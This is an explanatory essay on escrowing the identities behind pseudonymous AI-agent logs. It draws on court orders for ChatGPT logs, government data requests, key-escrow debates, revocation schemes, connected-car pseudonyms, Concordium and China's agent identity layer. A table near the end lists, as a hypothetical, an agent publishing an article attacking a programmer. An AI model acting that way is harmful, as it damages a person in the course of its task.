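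The next dispute was over how much of the log the news organisations could see. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and then settled for 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, after removing identifying details. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. It also warned that people might still be identifiable, citing the AOL searcher whom New York Times reporters had found.

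Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein found that the small sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on the use of the evidence gave users enough privacy. No rule obliged the court to choose the least intrusive method. Users had also given OpenAI their data voluntarily, unlike the people in an earlier case about secretly recorded telephone calls. Even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles were relevant, because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence.

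In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The order, quoted on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), requires the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details from these logs too.

A court that reasoned this way might see a pseudonymous agent log as data already made safe to disclose. Suppose a software company sued the keeper of the log in the running example and asked for a year's records. The court could order the keeper to produce all 876,000 records without involving the escrow keepers, since nobody would have asked for a name. The recipients could then try to identify the bakery from the contents, and the court might also order the escrow keepers to unlock the encrypted fields.

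The 20 million conversations did not include any from business customers or from software that uses OpenAI's API, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Many agents use models through an API, so the order probably affected few of them, but the court's reasons would apply equally to agents' logs.

### From a prompt to a name

The first known federal warrant for user data from OpenAI became public in October 2025. An undercover agent from the US Department of Homeland Security had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and responses (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). The government then obtained the warrant, which covered the name, address and payment data of whoever had entered the prompts, along with that person's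 other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet in response. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the crimes.

Like the oven seller, the investigators had a record and needed a name. But OpenAI held both the conversations and the account details, so one warrant to one company was enough. The warrant also covered much more than the prompts that led to the account, much as opening a monthly pseudonym exposes more than the disputed record.

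Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited, because the responses were so long and specific that they were unlikely to match a second account. A warrant for everyone who had asked about a certain address would be different, since it might identify a pizza courier as well as an arsonist. OpenAI requires government requests to identify the account unambiguously, though a company that can find one account from a prompt could presumably find hundreds the same way.

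After Google began to answer warrants for everyone who had been near a certain place, these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. It also fought a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the headquarters of the two main political parties before someone planted pipe bombs there. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes the dispute, which stayed secret for about three years.

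Pfefferkorn argues that the US Stored Communications Act, which protects e-mail and similar data, requires the government to get a warrant for prompts and responses. The application for the OpenAI warrant cited that law, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the investigator may have copied the citation from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the Grok model, but in that case it already knew whose account it wanted.

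A conversation with an AI model may also lack the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a federal ruling that a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, were not privileged, even though the defendant meant to use them when talking with an attorney. If the bakery asked its agent whether it had to pay for the oven, the seller's lawyers might be able to use the answer.

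### How many demands AI companies receive

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, e-mail address or payment history, and content requests are for prompts and responses. The table shows how many requests each company received and, where published, how many led it to disclose data.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
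|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43 led to disclosure) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 requests in its report for the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, the latest period on its *Trust & transparency* page. Some of the increase must reflect growth in users, but investigators also learn from one another which companies hold useful data.

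Most of these requests are narrow. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data about 307 accounts in response to 146 requests, or about two accounts per request. For content, the average was 1.4 accounts per request, though a single request could still have covered dozens. The companies also turn down many requests or find nothing to disclose. Anthropic provided data for seven of the 20 non-content requests it received in that period.

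OpenAI's disclosures in the second half of 2025 covered at most 392 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. For a log with 1,000 principals, that rate would require opening an identity about once in a thousand years. The real rate would surely be higher, because agents that spend money cause more disputes than chatbots that answer questions. The figures also exclude civil claims such as the oven seller's, which OpenAI handles separately.

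Companies also report users without waiting for a request. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic sent 15,079. The keeper of a private agent log could not name a principal in such a report. A keeper who noticed a crime in the readable part of a record would have to ask a court to open the pseudonym. This requirement would protect principals from mistaken reports but delay accurate ones.

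### Demands that users never hear about

Anthropic's policy is to notify users when a government asks for their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. For civil claims, OpenAI (2026) promises notice before disclosing anything, "where legally possible and appropriate". A bakery that received such notice could contest the seller's claim before losing its anonymity.

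Secrecy is common in criminal cases. The public learned of the OpenAI warrant only when a court in Maine unsealed it, and the xAI warrant was still sealed when Pfefferkorn wrote about it in 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) notes that subpoenas from the Department of Homeland Security typically become public only when a notified user goes to court or a company reports them. US law also restricts what companies may publish about national security demands. OpenAI could report only that it received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, so its users cannot tell whether it received any.

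The known cases are a poor sample because they include the demands that somebody fought or a court unsealed, and probably leave out many that an operator quietly obeyed. They can't be used to estimate how often improper requests succeed, or to check the probabilities in the earlier comparison of thresholds. They also provide little evidence about dividing the power to reveal a name. Helsingius held the whole table, OpenAI held both the conversations and the account details, and one university ran AN.ON's default cascade. None of these demands tested what happens when one of several independent escrow keepers refuses.

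## Preventing misuse of the power to reveal identities

Two escrow keepers who can open the record of the $18,000 payment can also open every other record in the log. They could illegally open all 12,000 of a year's pseudonyms with the keys and software they use for a single lawful request.

Computer scientists worked out this objection in detail during a long dispute over exceptional access, a way for the police to read encrypted data without the user's help.

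### The case against exceptional access

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, a device designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and the police could obtain both halves with a court order. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) argued that such systems are inherently less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption, even if several organisations share the keys. The US government gave up on key escrow in 2000. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) renewed the argument when the director of the FBI and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted messages.

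The log in the running example puts keys A and B and the bakery's name in escrow. The keys decrypt the details of a record, so escrowing them is ordinary key escrow on a small scale, and the case against exceptional access applies directly. Revealing the name doesn't decrypt anybody's messages, and the bakery can still encrypt its e-mail with keys that nobody else holds. But Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their analysis also covers systems that give the police direct access to unencrypted data, so each argument needs to be checked separately.

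Many messaging programs delete each encryption key right after using it, a practice called forward secrecy. Someone who steals a key today then can't decrypt last year's messages. Escrow rules this out, because somebody has to keep a key that still works on old data. If the police want to be able to look back one year, someone who steals the escrowed key could read a year's worth of data.

This also applies to names. If the keepers use one key for ten years, a thief who steals enough shares of it can open 120,000 pseudonyms. If they make a new key every month and destroy each one a year later, the thief can open about 12,000, or only 1,000 if the stolen shares are for a single month's key. The theft wouldn't expose the bakery's e-mail, but the log already shows what each pseudonym did, so the thief may need only the names.

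**Forgery.** Programs often use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to authenticate it, so anyone who obtains that key from escrow can also forge messages. Identity escrow avoids this risk as long as the keepers never hold agents' signing keys. A keeper who held one could fabricate a debt in the owner's name as well as reveal who the owner is. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues could find no legitimate use for escrowed signature keys, since an owner who loses one can get a replacement.

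**Complexity.** Every Clipper call carried a field containing the call's encrypted key. The receiving chip tested this field with a 16-bit checksum and refused calls that failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a caller could try random fields until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts. The call would then go through, but the police couldn't recover its key from the field.

U-Prove's zero-knowledge proof prevents the equivalent trick with names, but it needs more complex mathematics, which gives programmers more chances to make mistakes. Scale is less of a problem for a single log. The 1997 report describes a worldwide system with thousands of products, over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies and a two-hour deadline for each request. Three keepers who serve one log and a few courts have much less to do, although their work would grow if every country required escrow for every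 agent.

**Insiders and intruders.** Many countries require telephone companies to build in a way to carry out lawful wiretaps, a power similar to that of revealing identities, and it has been misused. Abelson and colleagues describe how unknown people used the wiretap function of a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen to 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the tapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, apparently for money. When the NSA tested switches built to meet the US government's wiretap rules, it found security problems in all of them.

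The largest known case became public in October 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other American carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had copied some information that police had requested under court orders. CISA later advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. A carrier's wiretap system cannot read such messages, and identity escrow does not remove the encryption.

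It doesn't protect the names, though, and a list of tapped telephone numbers can show a foreign intelligence service which of its people the FBI has discovered. Hackers from China had earlier looked through Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn the same thing. The escrow keepers therefore have to protect their files of past requests as well as their keys.

In 1997 Abelson and colleagues compared a key recovery service with a certification authority, which vouches for people's public keys. A thief who steals the authority's signing key can forge certificates but learns nobody's secrets, whereas theft of the recovery service's key may expose every user. A registry that only issued blind signatures would resemble the certification authority. Adding escrow keepers creates a more dangerous target, like the recovery service.

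Engineers would normally split such a valuable key among several holders and store the parts offline. According to the 2015 report, this is impractical for exceptional access because the police want data quickly. The oven seller can wait for weeks, so the three keepers can leave their shares in a safe. They also have time to examine each order, which matters because someone who stole a court's signing key could forge orders that pass every automatic check.

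Governments also wanted to recover keys without telling the owners. Abelson and colleagues objected that this removes the owner's vigilance, which they called "the first line of defense against misuse". In a dispute over a debt, there is usually no reason to keep the claim secret from the bakery.

The 2015 report suggests that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access. A British company whose messaging program is popular in China, for example, might have to give access to both governments. Identity escrow has the same problem when the bakery buys an oven abroad. Leaving the content encrypted may not help much, because a repressive government that has read a critical article often wants only its author's name.

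### Nine operators in nine countries

Chaum tried to answer these objections in PrivaTegrity by dividing the power more widely, so that nine operators would all have to cooperate to trace a user. He told Wired that it was "like a backdoor with nine different padlocks on it".

Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union called the plan a political gift to the director of the FBI, and the privacy activist Jacob Appelbaum called it key escrow for the whole planet. Techdirt's *Pioneer In Internet Anonymity Hands FBI A Huge Gift* (2016) pointed out that no outsider had audited the system and that an intelligence agency would need to break into only nine servers. Chaum replied that each operator would develop its own protections and eventually its own version of the software, so no single bug would affect all nine.

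The security of this design depends heavily on whether the nine servers share flaws. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of breaking into each server, the chance of breaking into all nine would be one in a billion. If there were also a 1% chance of a flaw that all nine shared, the risk would be about 1%, and adding more servers would barely reduce it. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Financial Cryptography 2016* (2016), Chaum suggested building the servers like the unattended seismic stations proposed for arms control, which are fairly easy to protect against tampering. The cryptographer Adi Shamir asked whether this was realistic when software vulnerabilities are everywhere.

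Other critics thought the system would fail to catch criminals. Bear, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, observed in *Chaum Has a Plan to End the Crypto War* that a criminal would need to bribe or blackmail only one operator to become untraceable. A government that controlled the server in its own country could also shield its agents while helping to trace everyone else. If each of the nine operators refused a lawful request with probability 0.1, they would fail to trace a user 61% of the time. Price asked in *There's a huge debate over an encryption expert's plan* why a terrorist would choose a traceable network when untraceable ones exist. This criticism applies less to an agent log, because sellers can insist on escrow.

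Ford had defended the design as an ordinary division of trust, but he still wanted to know who would choose and pay the operators. He also asked what the operators would do if a government threatened to block the service unless they identified people whom it called terrorists but others considered dissidents. Chaum planned to run the service from democratic countries, such as Switzerland, Canada and Iceland, and to make each operator publish its policy on cooperating with the police. Users could learn from these policies what to expect, but not whether the operators had followed them.

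*Chaum Fathers Bastard Child To RubberHose ... PrivaTegrity cMix* (Isaacson, 2016) compares the plan with Tor, which relies on a small group of directory authorities to tell users which relays exist. An attacker who took over these authorities could send new connections through hostile relays, but the false directory would remain as evidence. Nine operators who agreed to trace somebody might leave no evidence.

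### Openings that leave a public trace

Brorsson and Stankovski Wagner (2020), in *Publicly Accountable Privacy Revocation*, proposed credentials that an authority cannot open without making the public aware of it. Their later design with three other cryptographers, Brorsson, David and colleagues, in *PAPR* (2023), does this by hiding the escrow keepers from the authority. In the running example it would work roughly as follows:

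1. When the bakery gets its June credential, a random procedure picks a committee of, say, 20 other principals. The authority doesn't learn who they are.
2. The bakery divides its identity into 20 encrypted shares, one for each member, so that any 11 members can recover it together.
3. To open the credential, the authority has to post a request on a public bulletin board, because it has no other way to reach the committee.
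4. The members see the request and help the authority recover the name.

If the authority secretly controls one principal in ten, the chance that it controls 11 of the 20 members of a given committee is less than one in a million. The chance that it could secretly open even one of a year's 12,000 pseudonyms is below 1%.

However, the committee members are ordinary users, and some will have left by the time a court order arrives. If each member is unavailable with probability 0.3, lawful openings fail about 5% of the time; at 0.5, they fail 59% of the time. A lower threshold would reduce these failures but make secret openings easier. *Publicly Auditable Privacy Revocation in Practice* (2021) describes a working implementation and examines how such choices affect the users' computing load and the delay before a name is revealed.

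*Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (Li, Galindo and Wang, 2019) avoids depending on other users by giving the job to a program on a blockchain. The program runs automatically when its conditions are met, and the public ledger permanently records what happened. The program can check that a request is in the right form, but not whether somebody lied to the court.

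With PAPR, any auditor can check whether the authority has opened a particular credential, unless enough committee members conspire with the authority. Auditors can't tell from the board whether the request was justified. The bakery could watch the board for its own pseudonym and contest the seller's claim in time, but a fraudster could also watch the board and move the money.

### Accounting for sealed orders

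*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for cases that need temporary secrecy. When a judge seals an order, the court publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash of the order combined with a random string, so that others can detect it if the judge later changes the order.

In the running example, the keepers would refuse any order that didn't match a published commitment. After opening a pseudonym, they would publish a zero-knowledge proof that they had opened only the one in the order. When the seal expired, the court would publish the order and the random string so that anyone could check them against the hash. If the court missed the date, the public would at least know that an order was overdue.

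Courts can also add up their sealed orders without revealing how many each one issued. Suppose three courts have issued 3, 0 and 5. Working modulo 100, each splits its number into three parts that look random:

| | Part for court 1 | Part for court 2 | Part for court 3 | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1's orders | 41 | 70 | 92 | 3 |
| Court 2's orders | 15 | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| Court 3's orders | 88 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
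| Sum that each court publishes | 44 | 39 | 25 | 8 |

Each court sees only one part of each other court's number, so it can't tell how many orders either of the others issued. The published sums still give the correct total, 8.

These methods show the public that sealed orders exist, how many there are and that the keepers stayed within them. The public still has to trust that the judge had good reasons for the orders. The methods also would not expose two corrupt keepers who opened a record without an order, because those keepers would publish nothing. A hidden committee like PAPR's would make such secret openings much harder.

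### Protection against false accusation

Misuse can also mean naming the wrong person. Volunteers who run Tor's exit relays, the last computers that a user's traffic passes through, face this risk because websites see the relay's address instead of the user's. Michael Backes, Jeremy Clark and colleagues designed *BackRef* (2014) so that these volunteers can prove the traffic came from elsewhere. Each relay keeps a signed statement from the computer before it, tied to the keys for that connection. The exit relay can produce the middle relay's statement, the middle relay the entry relay's, and the entry relay the user's. A relay that discarded its statement would look like the source, so its operator has a reason to keep it.

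An investigator can use the statements to trace a suspicious request back towards its sender, but not to start with a named user and find the websites that person visited. Chaum's 1981 mixes can trace in both directions. The designers used ProVerif, a program that analyses cryptographic protocols, to verify that nobody can falsely attribute traffic to a relay or user, assuming that private keys stay private. This gives the volunteer evidence that a court can check without trusting any operator.

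Chaum and colleagues recommend a spot check for cMix that protects the operators in a similar way. The mixes reveal how they handled a random selection of items, which is likely to expose at least some of the cheats and never implicates an honest operator.

*Mutual Accountability Layer* (2022), by Vanesa Daza, Abida Haque and colleagues, aims to hold the manager who can reveal identities to account, as well as the users. It argues that such a manager could identify every user without anyone knowing, and that several organisations sharing the power could still abuse it together. In the oven case, this would let the bakery demand evidence about how the keepers came to open its record, just as the seller can demand evidence that the record is the bakery's.

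### Making every opening expensive

*Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018), by Charles Wright and Mayank Varia, proposes weakening the encryption of each message just enough that a government can break it by trying keys, without an escrow keeper. Wright and Varia estimated that designers could set the cost of breaking each message anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million. They estimated that designers could also require the government to solve a one-time puzzle, costing $100 million to several billion dollars, before it could read any messages. These costs are meant to let a government afford a few investigations but not mass surveillance.

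Applied to the names in the log, without the one-time puzzle, different prices would have these effects:

| Cost of opening one pseudonym | Share of the seller's $18,000 | Cost of opening a month's 1,000 pseudonyms | Cost of opening a year's 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.6% | $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| $1,000 | 6% | $1 million | $12 million |
| $10,000 | 56% | $10 million | $120 million |

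If each opening cost $1,000, the seller could afford to identify the bakery, and few snoops could afford to open the whole log. But a competitor who wanted only the bakery's name could also get it for $1,000, without asking a judge. A seller who had lost $500 would have to spend twice that to identify the bakery. Computing also gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, an opening that cost $1,000 in 2026 would cost about $31 in 2036, and anyone who had saved a copy of the log could wait for the price to fall.

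The method provides no proof to anyone and leaves no public trace, so it would be a poor replacement for the keepers, but it could be a useful addition to them. If each name came out of escrow locked in a puzzle that costs $1,000 to solve, two corrupt keepers would still have to spend $12 million to identify everyone in a year's records.

### Rules that no protocol can supply

None of these designs can determine which cases justify an opening. In 1981 Chaum gave default of payment as an example. In 2016 he suggested to Wired that operators could limit tracing to abuse that leads to death, real harm to people or "major economic malfeasance". An unpaid bill for $18,000 clearly meets the first standard but probably not the second. Limiting openings to serious crimes would leave the seller without a remedy, but allowing them for any debt would let someone invent a debt to find out who is behind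 a pseudonym. The log's rules could require principals to leave a deposit, from which a court could pay ordinary debts without learning a name, and reserve openings for larger losses and crimes.

The rules should also say when a person is told about a request to reveal their identity. The log's keeper can send a notice to a pseudonym without knowing whose it is, by posting it where the agent will look. The bakery could then settle or contest the claim anonymously. In a case of suspected fraud, the court could postpone the notice, but only until a fixed date, because otherwise the postponement might never end.

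Publishing the number of openings lets outsiders check it. With a threshold of two, every opening involves exactly two of the three keepers. If the courts report six openings in a year, the keepers' own counts should add up to 12, and any other total means somebody made a mistake or is hiding something. This check would not catch two keepers who both lied. Choosing a limit on the number of openings is harder. The 100 tracings a year that Chaum mentioned might be very few for a network with millions of users, but in this log they could expose one principal in ten.

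The power to open a record should expire. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues warned that an escrow keeper that must be able to decrypt old data for years might relax its security, go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor of the people it protects. A rule that keepers destroy each month's shares after, say, two years limits the damage, though the seller must then sue before the keepers do so. Nobody can prove that a keeper hasn't kept a copy, but if two of the three keepers destroy their shares, the third cannot recover the key alone.

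## Systems that already escrow the identity behind a machine

Engineers have already built systems that divide the power to identify whoever is behind a machine. American connected cars sign their messages with short-lived pseudonyms. Concordium, a blockchain company, says it can trace AI agents to their owners if a Swiss court orders it. Chinese government agencies have built a national identity layer for agents. For each system, the oven seller would want to know who checks the name, who holds which part of the link to it, what triggers an opening, who learns the result and what record remains.

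### Pseudonyms for cars

A connected car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second, so nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. It signs these messages because false ones would cause false alarms, which might lead drivers to switch the system off. But if a car always signed with the same key, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around town, and most private cars have a single registered owner.

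*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation. The system, known as SCMS, gives each car pseudonym certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a legitimate device. A car has at least 20 valid certificates at once, each expires after a week, and the car receives enough to last one to three years. At full scale, 300 million vehicles would need about 300 billion certificates a year, or about 1,000 each.

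In an earlier field trial, each certificate lasted only five minutes, so a car needed 105,120 a year. Americans commute for less than an hour a day on average, so over 95% of the certificates would have gone unused. The weekly set of 20 takes up less storage but gives less protection. A car that drives for an hour a day and changes certificates every five minutes makes 84 changes a week, so it uses each certificate about four times, and a listener can link those uses.

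A hacker who takes over one car can also use its 20 certificates to imitate 20 cars. *SECMACE* (2017), another design for vehicles, prevents this by allowing each vehicle only one valid pseudonym at a time. The bakery's single June pseudonym also prevents it, but makes a whole month of records linkable.

### How the issuers avoid learning a car's pseudonyms

When a technician sets up a car's radio unit in the SCMS, one organisation confirms that the unit is an approved model, and another gives it a long-term enrolment certificate. This certificate is the identity that the system keeps in escrow, and nobody in the system checks the driver's name.

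Two more organisations issue the pseudonyms. The registration authority sees a car's enrolment certificate but not its finished pseudonyms. The pseudonym authority signs the pseudonyms but doesn't know which car will receive them. To get thousands of certificates, the car sends only one public key for signing, from which the authorities derive all the others. The designers call these butterfly keys. The real system uses elliptic curves, but powers of 2 modulo 23 show the idea:

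1. The car picks a private key, 4, and sends the registration authority the public key, 2⁴ = 16, with a formula that generates a series of numbers.
2. The first number is 3. The registration authority computes 16 × 2³ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23, and passes the 13 to the pseudonym authority.
3. The pseudonym authority picks a random number, 2, and computes 13 × 2² = 52, which is 6. It signs the 6 as a pseudonym and encrypts the certificate and the random number so that only the car can read them.
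4. The car adds up its private key for this pseudonym: 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. This is correct, because 2⁹ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23.

The registration authority knows that 13 belongs to this car but cannot recognise 6 when the car uses it. The pseudonym authority knows that 13 became 6 but not which car 13 belongs to. An agent log could use the same method to turn a single request into 876 pseudonyms, one for each of the bakery's records in a year.

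The registration authority also acts as a kind of mix. It splits the requests from many cars into requests for single certificates and shuffles them before passing them to the pseudonym authority. In the prototype, it waits for 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever comes first. A shuffle of 10,000 covers 500 cars if each requests one week's 20 certificates, but only about three if each requests a three-year supply of 3,120. With so few cars, the pseudonym authority could often guess correctly that two certificates belong to the same car.

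A separate relay replaces each car's network address with its own, so the registration authority cannot tell where the car is, but the authority still knows the order of its own shuffle. *Towards Deploying a Scalable & Robust Vehicular Identity and Credential Management Infrastructure* (2016) criticised an earlier version of the SCMS because the organisation that knows a vehicle's identity also knows when and where the vehicle gets its pseudonyms, and might guess which pseudonyms belong to it. Guessing is harder because encryption hides the certificates from the registration authority and a car may wait months before using them.

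### Excluding a car without naming its owner

Two linkage authorities make it possible to recognise all of one car's certificates. Each makes up a secret number for the car, called a seed, and replaces it every week with its hash. It uses each week's seed to compute a value for each of that week's certificates. The pseudonym authority compares the two linkage authorities' values bit by bit, writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match, and puts the result in the certificate. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither linkage authority can recognise the result alone, because any result is possible without the other's value.

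Suppose a faulty car broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its real one, and oncoming drivers get collision warnings. Their cars report the false messages to a misbehaviour authority, which proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the pseudonym authority for the encrypted values behind the reported certificates, and then asks one linkage authority whether they belong to the same car. The linkage authority can answer with a simple yes or no.
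2. If the misbehaviour authority decides to exclude the car, the pseudonym authority supplies a hash of the original request. The registration authority uses the hash to find the enrolment certificate and stops issuing pseudonyms to that car. It does not reveal the enrolment certificate.
3. Both linkage authorities hand over the car's seeds for the current week. The misbehaviour authority publishes them, and other cars use them to recognise and ignore the excluded car.

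Nobody can reverse a hash, so if the exclusion happens in week 30, the published seeds identify the car's certificates from week 30 onwards but not from the first 29 weeks. This protects privacy better than opening the bakery's June pseudonym, which exposes everything the bakery's agents have already done that month.

The yes-or-no question could also protect innocent drivers. Someone with 20 valid certificates could sign 20 reports against the same car, as if they came from 20 witnesses. The misbehaviour authority could detect this by asking a linkage authority whether the witnesses' certificates all came from one car. A log that acted on complaints about agents would need a similar check, since one competitor could complain under several pseudonyms.

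This procedure involves no court and reveals no name. If the agent log worked this way, the bakery's agents could no longer trade, but the seller would still be missing $18,000. Chaum's 1985 proposal to withhold credentials from abusers had the same drawback. To identify the car's owner, a court would probably have to get the enrolment certificate from the registration authority, find out which car had that radio unit and then consult the vehicle register. Other designs provide for identification more directly. *SECMACE* keeps a link between each pseudonym and the vehicle's long-term identity so that somebody can hold the vehicle accountable, and *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) includes a separate Resolution Authority.

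The public can see the list of excluded cars but not the requests that led to it. Brecht and colleagues "strongly recommend" that the pseudonym and linkage authorities accept only authorised requests, limit their number and keep logs for regular audits. They also require different organisations to run the parts. A company that ran both the registration authority and the pseudonym authority could link every pseudonym to a device, so this safeguard fails if two organisations conspire or if one buys the other.

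### Where the vehicle system is in use

The figure of 300 billion certificates a year was a design target for when every American vehicle would take part. The government's prototype was expected to run only until December 2020, according to USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*. Commercial companies have since taken over, and USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* reports that several of them issue certificates for real deployments. In Florida, TrustPoint Systems and Integrity Security Services provide certificates for roadside equipment and vehicles, according to FDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*.

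An organisation called SCMS Manager develops and enforces security standards for the devices and the certificate providers, according to the University of Virginia. But 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), an industry report, found that the United States and Canada had no common policy for how providers should operate. A few providers had written their own policies, which 5GAA called incomplete. A customer who buys the whole service from one supplier therefore has to check whether separate organisations run the parts that must stay separate.

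### Concordium and the Swiss court order

Concordium runs a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, on which a company has checked the identity of every account holder. Concordium's *When the System Is Asked to Open* describes how investigators can find out who holds an account. The article promotes Concordium's own product, so it is not independent evidence that the procedure works.

The arrangement closely resembles the running example. A company called an identity provider checks the user's name and keeps it on file with an identifier. The account carries the same identifier in encrypted form, and three escrow keepers, which Concordium calls Privacy Guardians, share the power to decrypt it. Any two of the three are enough. If the bakery's agent had paid from a Concordium account, an opening would go like this:

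1. A legal body called the Authority obtains an order from a Swiss court.
2. The Authority shows the order and the encrypted identifier to the Guardians, and at least two of them decrypt their shares.
3. The Authority combines the shares and takes the identifier to the identity provider.
4. The identity provider looks up the identifier and returns the bakery's name.

The Authority learns the name, and the identity provider learns whom the court is investigating. Köpsell and colleagues' procedure would reveal the name only to the agency specified in the order. The Guardians and the identity provider never communicate directly, so the Authority controls what each of them sees.

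Concordium says that disclosure cannot begin without a court order, but people have to enforce that rule because the encryption enforces only the two-of-three threshold. As the company describes the process, two Guardians and the identity provider could technically identify the bakery without an order. Concordium's article mentions no public list of disclosures and no notice to the account holder, so outsiders might never learn that this had happened.

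Investigators can also start with a name. The identity provider finds the person's records, the Guardians decrypt the keys in them, and the Authority retrieves a full list of the person's accounts. Concordium contrasts this with a March 2026 case in which the US Treasury sanctioned people who had laundered $800 million for North Korea. The investigators knew the names but needed months to find 21 of the accounts. The same process would let a tax office with an order against the bakery's owner see every transaction on the owner's accounts, including those of any agents.

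Concordium presents the Swiss requirement as a protection, because Switzerland sets a high bar for disclosure and does not belong to the main intelligence-sharing alliances. The requirement would be less convenient for a seller in another country, who might need lawyers in two countries to recover $18,000 and would probably give up on a loss of $500.

### Can a forbidden action still occur?

Concordium also has a registry of AI agents, which records what each agent may do, including its spending limit, the types of asset it may use and the jurisdiction where it may operate. The company says that the blockchain itself enforces these limits by rejecting any action that isn't permitted, just as it rejects a payment larger than the account's balance.

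Even if the registry works exactly as described, this is true only of transactions on the blockchain and only of rules that a program can check. Suppose the bakery's agent may spend up to $20,000 in a single payment:

| What the agent does | Does the spending limit stop it? |
|---|---|
| Pays $30,000 for an oven | Yes |
| Pays $18,000 to the wrong account | No, because the amount is allowed |
| Makes ten payments of $18,000 | Only if there is also a limit on the total |
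| Pays from the bakery's ordinary bank account | No, because the payment is not on the blockchain |
| Publishes an article attacking a programmer | No, because it is not a transaction |

A list of approved payees might have stopped the misdirected payment. But if the agent copied the wrong account number from a false invoice, whoever maintained the list could have made the same mistake.

Concordium gives the example of a theft on 1 April 2026, when attackers took $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading service on another blockchain, in about 12 minutes. They had tricked the people who approve transactions into signing hidden authorisations in advance, and had manipulated the service's outside data sources so that it accepted a worthless token as security for loans. The transactions had the required signatures, so they were technically permitted. Concordium blames the lack of verified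 identities, which might have deterred the attackers or helped the police afterwards. But a rule based on signatures and prices can't stop people who obtain real signatures and falsify the prices. A limit that depends on outside facts, such as an agent's jurisdiction, has the same weakness.

A narrower version of the claim would still be useful in court. If the blockchain reliably enforces an agent's limits, a recorded payment proves that the limits in force at the time allowed it. The bakery couldn't argue that its agent had exceeded its spending limit, but it could still argue that the agent had paid the wrong account.

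### China's identity layer for agents

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe divides the link between an agent and a person between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's main economic planning agency, knows which agents belong together but not whose they are. Suppose the owner of the bakery registers as an individual:

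1. The owner opens the State Information Center's application, which redirects to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks the owner's face and confirms that a live person is present.
2. The ministry tells the Center that the person is real and sends a number, say 7302, called a pairwise reference. It always sends the Center the same number for this owner, but it would send any other organisation a different one.
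3. The Center creates a digital identifier for the owner without learning the owner's name.
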